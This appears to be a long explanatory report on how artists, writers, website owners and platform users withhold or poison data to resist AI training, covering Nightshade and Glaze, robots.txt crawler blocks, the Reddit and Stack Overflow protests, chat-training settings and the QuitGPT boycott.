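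The paper's best-known claim is that fewer than 100 poisoned images can "completely control" what Stable Diffusion XL, then the newest version, draws for one prompt. The detailed results are slightly weaker. With 100 poisoned images, an automatic classifier labeled 85% of the model's pictures as showing the wrong thing, and with 200 it labeled 96% that way. Poisoning one word also damaged related words, such as "puppy" and "husky" when the target was "dog", but barely affected unrelated ones.

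These numbers depend heavily on how the researchers trained the model. They updated a finished Stable Diffusion XL on 100,000 new images, plus the poisoned ones. If "dog" was as common in the new images' captions as in LAION-Aesthetic's, where it appears in about 0.1%, 100 poisoned dog images would have been mixed with only about 100 ordinary ones. Companies do update models this way, but they could well use far more images.

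The researchers also trained smaller models from scratch. For these, the number of poisoned images needed grew in proportion to the number of ordinary ones, at about 2% of the images related to the concept. They estimate that the large models had seen an average of 986,000 related images for each concept the researchers attacked. If the 2% ratio held at that scale, poisoning one concept in a large model trained from scratch would take about 20,000 images. That is a tiny share of the dataset but a lot of images to make, and the people making them would have to agree on which concept to poison and preferably on what the model should wrongly learn in its place. Shan, Ding and colleagues suggest this kind of coordination. Disney, for example, might poison "Cinderella" and join with other companies to poison "Mermaid".

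Many separate attacks could also combine to damage a whole model. When the researchers poisoned 250 concepts in Stable Diffusion XL with 100 images each, its pictures got worse even for prompts they had not targeted, and it scored almost as badly on standard quality measures as a model that outputs random noise. But this took 25,000 poisoned images, a quarter as many as the ordinary images in their usual update.

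People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. By 2025, Glaze and Nightshade together had reached 8.8 million downloads, according to the researchers who developed LightShed, a program for defeating both. The downloads show that many people wanted to resist, but not how many altered pictures ended up in training datasets. Nightshade's developers tested it only on models they had trained or updated themselves.

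### Independent tests of the protections

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) at ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind tested whether Glaze and two similar programs, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, would stop someone who was trying to get round them. They chose five historical and five contemporary artists, protected 18 pictures by each, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the protected pictures. For each program, they used the pictures as they were and then tried four ways of defeating the protection, all based on existing techniques.

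Human raters then compared pairs of new pictures, one from a model trained on an artist's protected work and one from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected work. Some raters chose the picture that better matched the artist's style, and others chose the one of higher quality. Raters would almost never choose the picture from the model trained on protected work if the protection worked perfectly, and would choose it about half the time if the protection did nothing.

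The most effective single method brought the typical score above 40% for all three programs. It worked about equally well on historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%). The makers of Glaze had criticised an earlier attack for working mainly on famous painters whose style the model already knew. The table gives the style scores for Glaze. Five of the artists are anonymous.

| Artist | Glaze, with no attempt to defeat it | Glaze, against the most effective method |
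|---|---|---|
| Contemporary artist 1 | 8% | 30% |
| Contemporary artist 2 | 36% | 44% |
| Contemporary artist 3 | 24% | 32% |
| Contemporary artist 4 | 56% | 58% |
| Contemporary artist 5 | 12% | 32% |
| Albrecht Dürer | 22% | 38% |
| Alphonse Mucha | 48% | 52% |
| Anna Ostroumova-Lebedeva | 26% | 44% |
| Edvard Munch | 38% | 48% |
| Edward Hopper | 38% | 38% |

Glaze had no measurable protective effect on the fourth artist's style, even when nobody tried to defeat it, while the first artist kept considerable protection. Each percentage is based on only 50 votes, so chance could easily explain a ten-point gap between two artists, but not a 48-point gap. The first artist may be hard to copy, since the model also imitated that artist's unprotected work badly. Glaze gives users no way to tell which of these artists they resemble.

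The middle column is hard to reconcile with the success rate of over 90% in the original tests. Hönig and colleagues attribute much of the difference to small changes in how they fine-tuned the model, which artists cannot control. The two studies also differed in what they asked and whom they asked. Glaze's makers had artists judge whether an imitation failed, while Hönig and colleagues used paid online raters because most of the artists they approached did not want to join a study that might discredit the tools. Artists would probably notice flaws that these raters missed, but most people who might buy an imitation instead of hiring the artist are not artists either.

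Hönig and colleagues told the toolmakers about their findings before publishing, and the Glaze team released version 2.1, designed to resist the study's methods. *GLEAN* (2024) soon reported promising results against that version too.

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presented a program that recognises altered pictures and removes the alterations. In tests, it detected 99.98% of Nightshade images without wrongly flagging any clean ones, and it also worked on Glaze. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reported that ordinary image models could remove such alterations without special training. On Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist, they outperformed an earlier attack.

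LightShed's ability to remove the poison matters more than its ability to detect it. Shan, Ding and colleagues had argued that a developer that detected and discarded poisoned pictures would be giving the artists what they wanted. That argument holds as long as the developer can only discard the pictures. But the University of Cambridge (2025), where some of LightShed's creators work, says the program makes them usable for training again. A developer that cleans the pictures can train on the artist's work, and the artist has no sign that the protection failed.

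### Why the artist is at a disadvantage

Artists have to protect a picture before posting it, and anyone who saves a copy can wait for a better way to defeat the protection. Replacing the picture later with a more strongly protected version does not help much, because the old one may survive in an archive or on a hard drive. The protection also has to withstand every present or future attack, while the person training the model needs only one that works. Hönig and colleagues conclude from this that better software cannot solve the problem, and warn that a false sense of security may lead artists to post work they would otherwise have kept offline.

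In their 2023 paper, the makers of Glaze acknowledged that a future method might defeat it and expose pictures that artists had already cloaked. They told users on their website, on social media and by email that Glaze was "not a permanent solution", and presented it as a way to gain time while courts and legislators caught up. Foerster and her colleagues said they wanted to help artists develop stronger tools, and did not present LightShed as a reason to give up.

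Temporary protection has some value. In the Glaze survey, more than 81% of artists said their style had changed over their careers, and half of those were less concerned about someone copying their old work. For them, a cloak that lasts three years might be enough. A cloak can also stop a hobbyist who doesn't know it is there or can't be bothered to remove it. But a large company can clean millions of pictures with one program, and it has a strong incentive to do so if poisoned pictures are damaging its model. The bargaining power Nightshade gives artists depends on a licence costing that company less than the cleaning, and each new removal tool makes this less likely.

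### Writers and artists who withdraw

Fiction writers have no close equivalent of Glaze, since readers notice a changed word much sooner than a changed pixel. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (Taylor, Mire and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of fan-fiction writers taking their stories off the public web, and of others writing sexually explicit stories to spoil the data. On Archive of Our Own, a large fan-fiction site, writers can lock a story to keep out crawlers that don't log in, but this also keeps out readers without an account. Other writers leave their stories public and add a note at the top asking that they not be used for AI. A fan-fiction writer who described these notes to Taylor and colleagues doubted that they would stop anybody.

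That writer was one of 15 queer artists in the United States the researchers interviewed between March and May 2024. The group also included illustrators, a game designer and a man who crochets presents for his friends. Only one lived mainly off their art, so the group differs from the professionals in the Glaze survey. Most disliked generative AI, although the invitation had asked for people with either positive or negative views. The researchers do not claim that the group represents queer artists in general.

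Few of them talked about making a model worse. Several refused to use AI tools out of solidarity with artists whose work had been used to train them or who were losing jobs. One illustrator called this refusal "deliberate", and the fan-fiction writer felt guilty about having once asked ChatGPT to explain a technical concept. Many made art as gifts or to find other queer people, and they wanted to keep communities in which people make things for each other. Taylor and colleagues call this "world-building", an idea they take from the queer theorist José Esteban Muñoz, who held that refusing the present order can be a way of creating a different one. The artists spoke more about consent, jobs and caring for people, so the claim about world-building is partly the researchers' interpretation.

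Refusal of this kind can succeed even if no developer notices it, but it has drawbacks. Some of the artists' communities had become suspicious, and people wrongly accused artists of using AI. The fan-fiction writer had friends who now recorded themselves drawing to prove the work was theirs. One interviewee liked data poisoning for a different reason, hoping it would make image generators produce stranger and more interesting pictures.

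If queer artists withdraw their work, models may also learn about queer life mainly from outsiders. Taylor and colleagues respond that being left out of a dataset harms only people who want to be in it, and many of the artists they interviewed did not. This is a good argument for those artists, but a weaker one for queer people who use the models, want to be portrayed well, and have no say in what the artists decide.

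Asking permission would not have satisfied everyone either. One fan artist thought it would make AI "a lot more ethical" but still worried that people would use a model trained on her work to make derogatory pictures of others. Another artist, who makes pottery and prints, did not trust companies to respect an opt-out and had stopped posting work online, sharing it only in person, mostly with friends.

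## 2023 to 2026: Websites close themselves to AI crawlers

### GPTBot and the first blocks

Website owners can refuse a crawler without special software, but few knew there was anything to refuse because OpenAI had collected the training data for its early models without announcing it. On 7 August 2023 the company added a page about its crawler, GPTBot, to its online documentation, including the robots.txt lines that would keep the crawler out. According to ITPro's *OpenAI quietly unveils GPTBot dedicated web crawler*, OpenAI made no official announcement, and people who follow AI spotted the page.

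HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response centre, pointed out that the opt-out came too late for ChatGPT and GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021. An OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat that the company already filtered out sources with paywalls. If that filter worked, newspapers that charge for every article had little to lose by leaving GPTBot unblocked.

News organisations blocked it anyway. Within three weeks, the *New York Times*, CNN, Reuters, the *Chicago Tribune* and Australian Community Media, which owns 100 local publications, had done so (Jones, 2023). French outlets such as France 24, Mediapart and Radio France also blocked it (The Japan Times, 2023). A CNN review, republished by KTVZ, found that Disney, the *Washington Post*, Condé Nast and many others had quietly done the same. So had some companies outside the news business, including Amazon and Quora.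 At the end of August, the company Originality.ai checked 759 robots.txt files from the 1,000 most popular websites and found the block in 69 of them, or about 9%, according to The Decoder.

The *New York Times* was negotiating with OpenAI at the time and considering a lawsuit. The Data Leverage blog post *A Harbinger of the Future of Content?* (2023) described the newspaper as starting a data strike, in which robots.txt would withhold future articles and a lawsuit might remove past ones. The post also said the newspaper might fail on its own, because a strike needs many participants and a rival paper that embraced AI might end up ahead. "Strike" is the right word only if publishers who take the same step within weeks of each other, without a common demand, are acting together.

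### An audit of 14,000 websites

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, measured how far the blocking had spread by April 2024. They examined about 14,000 websites whose text went into C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public training datasets made from Common Crawl. The sample combined the 2,000 sites that supplied the most tokens to each dataset (about 3,950 in all, because the lists overlapped) with 10,000 random sites from the ten million that appear in all three. For each site, they checked monthly copies of its robots.txt file and terms of service in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, from January 2016 on.

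The researchers counted a site's text as restricted if its robots.txt file barred at least one of seven organisations from the whole site. The seven were OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. By this measure, at least 5% of the text in C4 was restricted, as was at least 28% of the text from its largest sites. Based on terms of service instead, the figure for C4 was 45%.

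All of this text was still in C4, which dates from April 2019. The percentages estimate how much a developer would have to leave out if it collected the same sites again in 2024 and obeyed their rules.

The first two figures differ because large sites are unlike the rest of the web. The table gives the share of sites with each feature, averaged over the three datasets.

| | 100 largest sites | 2,000 largest sites | Random sites |
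|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt bars an AI organisation | 38.4% | 26.5% | 3.4% |
| Terms of service restrict crawling or AI | 64.1% | 51.2% | 15.7% |
| News site or periodical | 45.6% | 50.0% | 5.3% |
| Site of an organisation or person | 15.3% | 12.7% | 71.2% |
| Has a paywall | 31.8% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Carries advertisements | 54.6% | 53.2% | 5.4% |

Half of the 2,000 largest sites publish news, and many of them depend on advertising or subscriptions. A typical random site belongs to a plumber, a church or a hobbyist, who may never have opened the robots.txt file. But the random sites represent millions of others, which together supply most of the text. If small sites restrict their text at the same 3.4% rate, the 28% and 5% figures are consistent when the largest sites supply about 7% of C4, since 7% of 28% plus 93% of 3.4% is roughly 5%.

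The 45% is a rough estimate of the share of C4 restricted by websites' terms of service. The figure in the detailed results is 43.2%, give or take 15 percentage points. Many sites' terms banned automated copying before chatbots existed, and terms that mention generative AI became common only in 2024. Longpre and colleagues found that terms-of-service restrictions had grown by 26% to 53% in a year, depending on the dataset, which implies that they already covered around a third of C4 in spring 2023. Most crawlers ignore terms of service, though a website's owner may be able to sue over them.

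Even the 28% overstates what most developers would lose, because it includes every site that bars any of the seven organisations. OpenAI's crawlers were barred from 25.9% of the text from C4's largest sites, Anthropic's from 13.3%, Google's AI crawler from 9.8% and Meta's from 4.1%. Site owners apparently block the names they know, which gives an advantage to developers they haven't heard of. About 4.5% of sites mistakenly barred "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", names that Anthropic says are not its own, but left out its real crawler, ClaudeBot.

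The speed of the change is less open to dispute. In mid-2023, robots.txt files restricted about 1% of the text in the three datasets, and by April 2024 they restricted 5% to 7%. On the largest news sites, the share rose from 3% to nearly 45% in a year. The researchers forecast that restrictions would cover another 2 to 4 percentage points of the full datasets by April 2025. But much of the rise came right after OpenAI and Google gave site owners crawler names to block, and it is hard to tell from past trends whether that was a one-off rush or part of steady growth.

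### How the choice of websites changes the answer

The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, checked the robots.txt files of the 15 most widely used news sites in each of ten countries throughout 2023. By the end of the year, 48% were blocking OpenAI and 24% were blocking Google's AI crawler. Nearly all the sites that blocked Google's crawler (97%) also blocked OpenAI. Some publishers may have left Google's crawler unblocked for fear of losing their place in its search results, although Google uses separate names in robots.txt for search and AI.

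The proportion of sites blocking OpenAI ranged from 79% in the United States to 20% in Mexico and Poland. Each country's sample is so small that one publisher's decision changes the national figure by about seven percentage points. Comparisons by type of outlet use larger groups. Among newspapers and magazines, 57% blocked OpenAI, compared with 48% of broadcasters and 31% of outlets that began online.

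Two counts from 2026 look quite different. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, checked about 500 publishers and found that 38.1% barred GPTBot. Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* covers 11,100 of the world's most popular sites and found that 8.4% had a rule against GPTBot by name. The table shows these with the earlier counts.

| Websites counted | Date | What counts as blocking | Share |
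|---|---|---|---|
| Top news sites, United States (Reuters Institute) | End of 2023 | Barring OpenAI's crawlers or all crawlers | 79% |
| Top news sites, ten countries (Reuters Institute) | End of 2023 | Barring OpenAI's crawlers or all crawlers | 48% |
| 1,000 most popular sites (Originality.ai) | Early 2024 | Barring OpenAI | About 33% |
| Random sites in three datasets (Longpre and colleagues) | April 2024 | Barring at least one of seven organisations | 3.4% |
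| About 500 publishers (IPTC) | 2026 | Barring GPTBot | 38.1% |
| 11,100 popular sites (Zyte) | September 2026 | Barring GPTBot by name | 8.4% |
| 11,100 popular sites (Zyte) | September 2026 | Barring any AI crawler by name | 12.7% |
| 11,100 popular sites (Zyte) | September 2026 | Barring any AI crawler by name, or all crawlers | 39.9% |

Zyte's list is eleven times as long as Originality.ai's, so it includes more lower-ranked sites that have no reason to care about AI crawlers. Its lower blocking rate, 8.4% compared with a third, therefore doesn't necessarily mean that most blockers have changed their minds since 2024. In Zyte's data, 64% of newspapers bar an AI crawler by name, compared with only 2% or 3% of sites in transport and logistics. For the million most visited sites, figures from Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest that at most about a fifth barred an AI crawler by name, since the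 rest had no robots.txt file or only blanket rules.

Zyte's headline figure of four in ten sites should be treated with particular caution. The company sells web-scraping tools, and most of that figure comes from the 27.2% of sites that it says bar all crawlers without naming an AI one. That share is surprisingly large, given how much popular sites depend on search engines. A November 2026 count found that only about 2% of publishers, who have the most reason to shut crawlers out, refuse them by default.

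The results also depend on which publishers are counted. IPTC kept publishers in its sample even if they had blocked its own crawler, because excluding them would have removed those most likely to refuse AI.

### From lists of banned crawlers to lists of permitted ones

A publisher that bans crawlers by name always has an out-of-date list. Known Agents, a company that identifies bots, now tracks more than 2,000 related to AI, and most English-language news publishers name only a fraction of them. IPTC found that publishers tend to bar either no AI bots or many. 50.9% barred none of the 63 it checked for, and 24.2% barred more than twenty.

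Some large publishers have turned the list around, so that it names the crawlers they admit. The following file lets in Google's search crawler and OpenAI's, and refuses everything else:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /
```

Some news publishers disallow every crawler that isn't on an approved list, including new ones. *The Atlantic* said in late 2025 that it admitted only bots that come with a licensing deal or bring it significant traffic. Reuters and *Time* had adopted similar lists by June 2026 (Southern, 2026, *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*). Dow Jones, which publishes the *Wall Street Journal*, *Barron's* and *MarketWatch*, adopted this approach for all its consumer news sites in May 2026 (Deck, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*). The *Journal* permits more than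 60 bots, including search engines and three OpenAI bots.

The magazine publisher People Inc. went further by blocking unapproved bots at the server. When it began doing this by default in early 2026, the number of bots it blocked rose from 2,000 to more than 30,000. Some AI companies have not obeyed the lists in robots.txt files.

Default refusal is still rare. The 2% in Known Agents' count is roughly 20 of 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites. Many of those 20 belong to News Corp, which owns Dow Jones, *The Times* and *The Sun* in Britain, and *The Australian*. A few companies therefore account for much of the trend, although AI developers would probably miss their articles.

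These lists also block people who don't work on commercial AI. Longpre and colleagues warned in 2024 that blanket bans would hurt academic researchers and web archives, and in IPTC's count 11.4% of publishers blocked an Internet Archive crawler. A new search engine would have to ask each publisher to add it to the list, which already includes Google.

A website that refuses all crawlers by default still leaves open what the crawlers it permits may do with its pages. Under the training signal that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed in October 2026, a rule for all crawlers never counts as a statement about training (Sasson, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*). A newspaper that uses a file like the one above would have to add a separate group of lines to refuse training through the new signal.

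### What site owners want

Dow Jones wants AI companies to sign contracts for access to its content. Nolly Evans, its chief development officer, told Deck that the new policy signals to other companies that "they must negotiate and partner directly with us for content access". Robert Thomson, the chief executive of News Corp, told AI companies on television to "pay us for our journalism, or we'll sue you". The *Journal* permits OpenAI's bots, which fits this account because OpenAI already has a licence from News Corp.

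Other owners complain about the load on their servers. A site pays for the bandwidth and computing power that each visit uses, even if no person reads the page. Bots made about 34% of page views on more than 5,000 randomly chosen sites in the 90 days before Deck's report, according to Known Agents. It classes about 29% of those bots as AI-related, so AI companies cause only part of the problem.

A small publisher may object to the lack of credit. Nakashima (2026), in *AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign*, explains that Bay City News, a local news organisation in California, adopted firmer blocks because AI bots were taking and repackaging journalism without acknowledgement. The Reuters Institute adds the worries that a chatbot answering from news articles will attribute its own errors to the publisher and that readers will never click through to the site. Some owners want to protect privacy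 or sell the data themselves, and others object to AI and would refuse at any price.

A robots.txt file doesn't record why a site blocks crawlers, and a rule such as "Disallow: /" may be older than the dispute over AI. The Reuters Institute found publishers in Mexico and Poland that were "blocking" Google's AI crawler before it existed, because they had long barred all crawlers. Zyte concedes that it can't distinguish a deliberate refusal of AI from a setting that someone chose a decade ago. The same is true of "noarchive", a tag that was originally used to tell search engines not to keep a copy of a page. Microsoft later began treating it as a refusal of AI, so IPTC counts it separately to avoid including publishers who never meant it that way. According to Rijo, Microsoft will stop treating the tag as an AI opt-out on 1 March 2027, and owners who use it for that purpose will need another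 way to opt out.

Rules that treat crawlers differently are better evidence of site owners' motives. In Zyte's data, sites that bar GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, outnumber those that explicitly allow it by five to one. The ratio is twelve to one for Common Crawl's CCBot, but only two to one for OpenAI's search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, which can send sites readers. An owner who admits the search crawler and bars the training crawler is probably not thinking mainly of server load, especially since OpenAI says it may crawl a site only once for both purposes if the site allows both. The owner seems to want visitors without contributing to training, but might still agree to training for a fee.

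The reason for a block determines what would end it. An owner worried about bandwidth might accept a slower crawler or a single download of the whole site. A publisher in Dow Jones's position would open its site once the contract was signed, while a writer who opposes AI would refuse both offers. Counting all these blocks together measures how much text is off limits, but it overstates the support for any single demand. The count can also include a rule that somebody wrote in 2012 and forgot, which isn't evidence of any demand.

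## 2023 to 2026: Users leave platforms and withhold their chats

### The Reddit blackout

Reddit is a discussion site divided into communities called subreddits. Users write the posts, unpaid moderators run the communities, and the company keeps everything on its servers. A moderator can make a subreddit private, which hides its posts from the public and therefore from crawlers. In June 2023, the moderators of thousands of subreddits did this together.

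The moderators were protesting against new charges for Reddit's API, which other companies' software uses to read and write posts. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, had told the *New York Times* that April that Reddit did not need to give its data to some of the world's largest companies for free. *Reddit blackout announcements*, a collection of notices from 5,351 subreddits, lists different concerns among the moderators: the cost to independent phone apps, a worse experience for users and the possible loss of moderation tools. The blackout withheld a large amount of text from AI developers, but it was not aimed at them. Its main demand was a cheaper API, which might even have made the text easier for them to get.

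Huffman wrote to staff that the company had "not seen any significant revenue impact so far" and that the protest would pass (Morris, 2023). The memo leaked and made the moderators angrier. Platformer's *Reddit doubles down* reports that private subreddits grew from around 7,000 to more than 8,400 in a day, and that hundreds extended the two-day protest indefinitely. Reddit agreed to restore moderators' access to an archiving tool but kept the charges. Huffman then said the remaining subreddits would not stay offline indefinitely, even if Reddit had to find new moderators (Fortune, 2023).

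Reddit could threaten to replace moderators because it still had all the posts. A new moderator could reopen a subreddit with its archive intact, and crawlers could later collect pages they had missed while it was closed.

Some users deleted their posts, only to find them online again. They suspected Reddit of restoring them, but other users offered more ordinary explanations. Reddit's list of a person's activity goes back only 1,000 items, so a deletion program that works through the list can miss older ones. The blackout may also have prevented some deletions, because such a program couldn't reach posts in private subreddits. Those posts became visible again when the subreddits reopened.

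Deleted posts are also weak evidence of protest, because Reddit users delete so much anyway. *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts* (Reagle, 2023) found that users deleted roughly half of submissions, most within the first day or week. Some of the 30 people Reagle interviewed had deleted posts because they had solved their problem or received unpleasant replies. Most didn't mind if copies survived elsewhere, as long as nobody could easily connect them to their other activity. Someone who wants to keep text from AI developers has more reason to mind surviving copies. Pushshift, an independent archive of Reddit, had trouble keeping up with deletion requests, and people used it to look up deleted messages, according to *Reddit, Pushshift, and deletion*.

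### Stack Overflow's deal with OpenAI

The protest at Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, was directly about AI. In May 2024 the company announced a partnership that gave OpenAI access to its posts through an API. According to the announcement, quoted in Bilic Arar's *Do not delete*, OpenAI would use the community's content and feedback to improve its models and credit the community in ChatGPT. According to TechRadar's *Stack Overflow bans users for altering answers to protest OpenAI deal*, Stack Overflow would benefit from OpenAI's expertise in generative AI. The companies did not disclose a price.

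Protesters overwrote their answers on Stack Overflow, which restricts deletion but allows editing. "I'm just going to delete/deface my answers one by one," one user wrote, according to ITPro. The site keeps earlier versions, and moderators restored the answers and suspended the accounts. The Decoder's *Stack Overflow community and OpenAI clash again over ChatGPT* (2024) mentions a user who was banned for seven days for changing his top-rated answers.

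Other users faced longer bans. A moderator on the sister site Server Fault, yagmoth555, wrote that staff had told moderators to suspend people for 30 days for a first offence, without a warning, because undoing so many edits took a long time. The moderator disapproved of vandalism and sent suspended users to the company's legal form for data-protection requests, calling it the best way to protest.

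Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, put the number of protesters in the "low hundreds" out of 100 million users, according to ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit, Stack Overflow*. That comparison makes the protest look smaller than it was, since most users of a site like this only read it. A few hundred people with highly rated answers could matter a good deal in their subjects. But the figure suggests that very few contributors tried to withdraw their work, and the company reversed what they did.

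### Who holds the copy and signs the licence

Stack Overflow's terms make every contribution "perpetually and irrevocably licensed" to the company. Users can stop contributing, but as Plagiarism Today's *Is Your Community Selling You Out to AI?* (2024) points out, they can do little about what they have already posted. They are also not parties to Stack Overflow's contract with OpenAI, so they cannot refuse to renew it, as a newspaper that licenses its own articles can. If they close their accounts, the licence remains in force and their answers stay on the site.

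Reddit is in a similar position, and more is known about what it earns from licensing. It licensed its data to Google in February 2024, eight months after the blackout (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026, *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*). Reuters reported a price of about $60 million a year. In its prospectus that month, Reddit valued its data-licensing contracts at a total of $203 million over two to three years. It signed an agreement with OpenAI in May but did not disclose the price.

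Privacy law also lets people in the European Union and Britain ask a company to erase their personal data, but a platform can argue that an answer about sorting a list is no longer personal once the platform has removed the author's name. Other copies also exist, because Stack Overflow has long published its archive for anyone to download. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that posts from Stack Overflow's network were included in the training data for the first Llama model and in a public dataset called The Pile. A user who leaves therefore withholds mainly their future answers.

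### Why people stopped asking questions

Stack Overflow has lost far more text because people stopped writing it. The table shows the number of new questions, from a public query of the site's database reported in KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026).

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014, the peak | 207,169 |
| November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT | 109,120 |
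| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The site was declining long before ChatGPT, and many programmers blame moderators who closed questions quickly and were unfriendly to beginners. But the decline averaged about 0.6% a month from the peak to November 2022, and about 10% a month after that. The true fall is probably steeper, because the query leaves out deleted questions and older questions have had more time to disappear. PPC Land notes that the count doesn't measure how many people still read the roughly 24 million existing questions.

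A few hundred protesters can't explain a drop of this size, and overwriting old answers doesn't reduce the number of new questions. To find out how much ChatGPT contributed, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites where they expected ChatGPT to matter less. Two were its Russian-language version and a Chinese programming site, since OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The others were about advanced mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. The researchers counted questions and answers together each week from January 2022 to May 2023 and fitted this model:

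```
log(posts) = platform + week + β × (Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release)
```

The platform term accounts for differences in the sites' sizes, and the week term for anything that affected all five at once, such as a holiday. β is the change specific to Stack Overflow after the release. The estimated fall averaged about 15% over the first six months and reached about 25% by the end. In absolute terms, weekly posts fell from around 60,000 to 40,000, after years of falling by about 7,000 a year. The researchers regard 25% as a minimum, because ChatGPT probably took some questions from the other four sites too.

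Ibrahim and Zaki object that comparing Stack Overflow with other websites can't separate ChatGPT's effect from anything else that happened only to Stack Overflow. They compared 26 Reddit communities that give factual advice, on subjects such as law and computer repairs, with 90 hobby communities such as knitting. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones, and the researchers could rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. They also ran the same analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT's release and found differences between types of community as large as the effects other researchers had attributed to ChatGPT.

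This is a good reason to doubt the exact figure of 25%, but a weaker reason to doubt that most of Stack Overflow's questions moved to AI, given how much faster the site declined afterwards. Reddit may be harder to replace, since a person asking about a difficult landlord may want to hear from someone who has had one. The main comparison also ends in May 2023, just before the blackout, so it can't show whether that protest drove people away.

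The kinds of question that disappeared also point to substitution, since users taking part in a boycott would have no obvious reason to stop asking easy questions about Python first. Han and colleagues analysed 2.27 million questions about 30 programming languages. Three years after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions was about 80% below the level projected from the earlier trend, and the fall was generally steeper for languages with more existing questions for a model to learn from. They also had a language model sort 54,600 questions about Python, a popular language, by difficulty. Basic questions fell from an average of 33.5% of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% by the end, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%.

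Programmers' own accounts fit this explanation. The share who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 64% of respondents said they visited the site less often for simple questions, according to a company statement reproduced in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026).

Advanced questions make up a rising share of Python questions, but their number may still have fallen below the earlier trend. If Python questions fell by the same 80% as the rest, a share 3.6 times as large would leave roughly a quarter fewer advanced questions than that trend would have produced. Researchers disagree about who has left. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar declines among beginners and experts in the first six months. A University of Auckland study followed 24,304 contributors over 17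 months and found that those with the highest reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026).

These people's writing can disappear from future datasets even if they don't object to AI. When a programmer asks ChatGPT why a database keeps crashing, the question and any solution stay in a private chat, where the next person can't find them. OpenAI may be able to train on that chat, but its competitors can't. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that this could strengthen whichever company already has the most users. The move to private chats may therefore have the opposite effect of a data strike, by shifting data from the public web to that company.

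### Settings for training on chats

Chatbot users can withhold this material by changing a setting. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all trained on consumers' chats unless the user objected, and excluded business customers by default. ChatGPT's setting was called "Improve the model for everyone". In Google's Gemini, refusing training also meant giving up saved chat history, a drawback for anyone who wanted to return to an old conversation.

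Anthropic had been the exception, but on 28 August 2025 it announced that it would start training on the chats and coding sessions of people with free and personal paid accounts unless they refused. Existing users saw a notice with the switch already set to allow training. If users accepted, Anthropic could keep their data for five years instead of 30 days. The change covered new chats and old ones that people resumed. Google also broadened its terms in 2025 so that it could use a sample of the files people uploaded to Gemini to improve its services.

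A default like this probably determines whether most people share their chats, since many will never open the settings page. Only the companies can count how many users have refused, and Anthropic and Google gave no figure when they announced these changes. This makes refusal much harder to study here than with robots.txt, which anyone can read. It also makes collective pressure difficult, because users can't tell how many others have refused.

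In *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution*, Vincent recommends withholding data by default and sharing it only in return for direct benefits or much more openness about how a company uses it. Vincent also suggests exporting chat histories and occasionally changing providers, so that leaving is easy if a reason arises, as it did for many people in early 2026.

### The QuitGPT boycott

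In late February 2026, Anthropic refused to give the US Department of Defense unrestricted use of its models. Within hours, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the department's classified network. The QuitGPT campaign urged people to stop using ChatGPT, accusing OpenAI of accepting terms that would permit mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The campaigners wanted a public, legally binding promise not to take part in either, according to Open Magazine's *‘QuitGPT’*. Outlook Business' *‘Cancel ChatGPT' Movement* reports that users had other grievances, including political donations and OpenAI's alleged ties to the US immigration agency ICE.

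By 2 March the campaign claimed more than 1.5 million participants, including people who had cancelled a subscription, shared a message on social media or signed up on the campaign's website (Farrant, 2026, *'Cancel ChatGPT'*). The claim later rose to 2.5 million, which some news outlets reported as the number of people who had left. Even if all 2.5 million had left, they would have been less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users (FOX 13 News, *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*).

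Independent figures confirm a reaction against ChatGPT but don't show how many people took part. The market research firm Sensor Tower recorded a sharp rise in uninstalls of the ChatGPT app and in one-star reviews. NDTV's *Over 2.5 Million Users Boycott ChatGPT. Here's Why* reports that US uninstalls rose 295% from one day to the next, but this could still be a small number of people if few uninstall the app on an ordinary day. Claude also overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*). App rankings mostly reflect new downloads, and some may have come from people who had read about the dispute and were curious.

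Someone who leaves a chatbot can deprive its developer of money, training data or both, depending on the account and its settings.

| What the person does | Subscription revenue | New chats for training |
|---|---|---|
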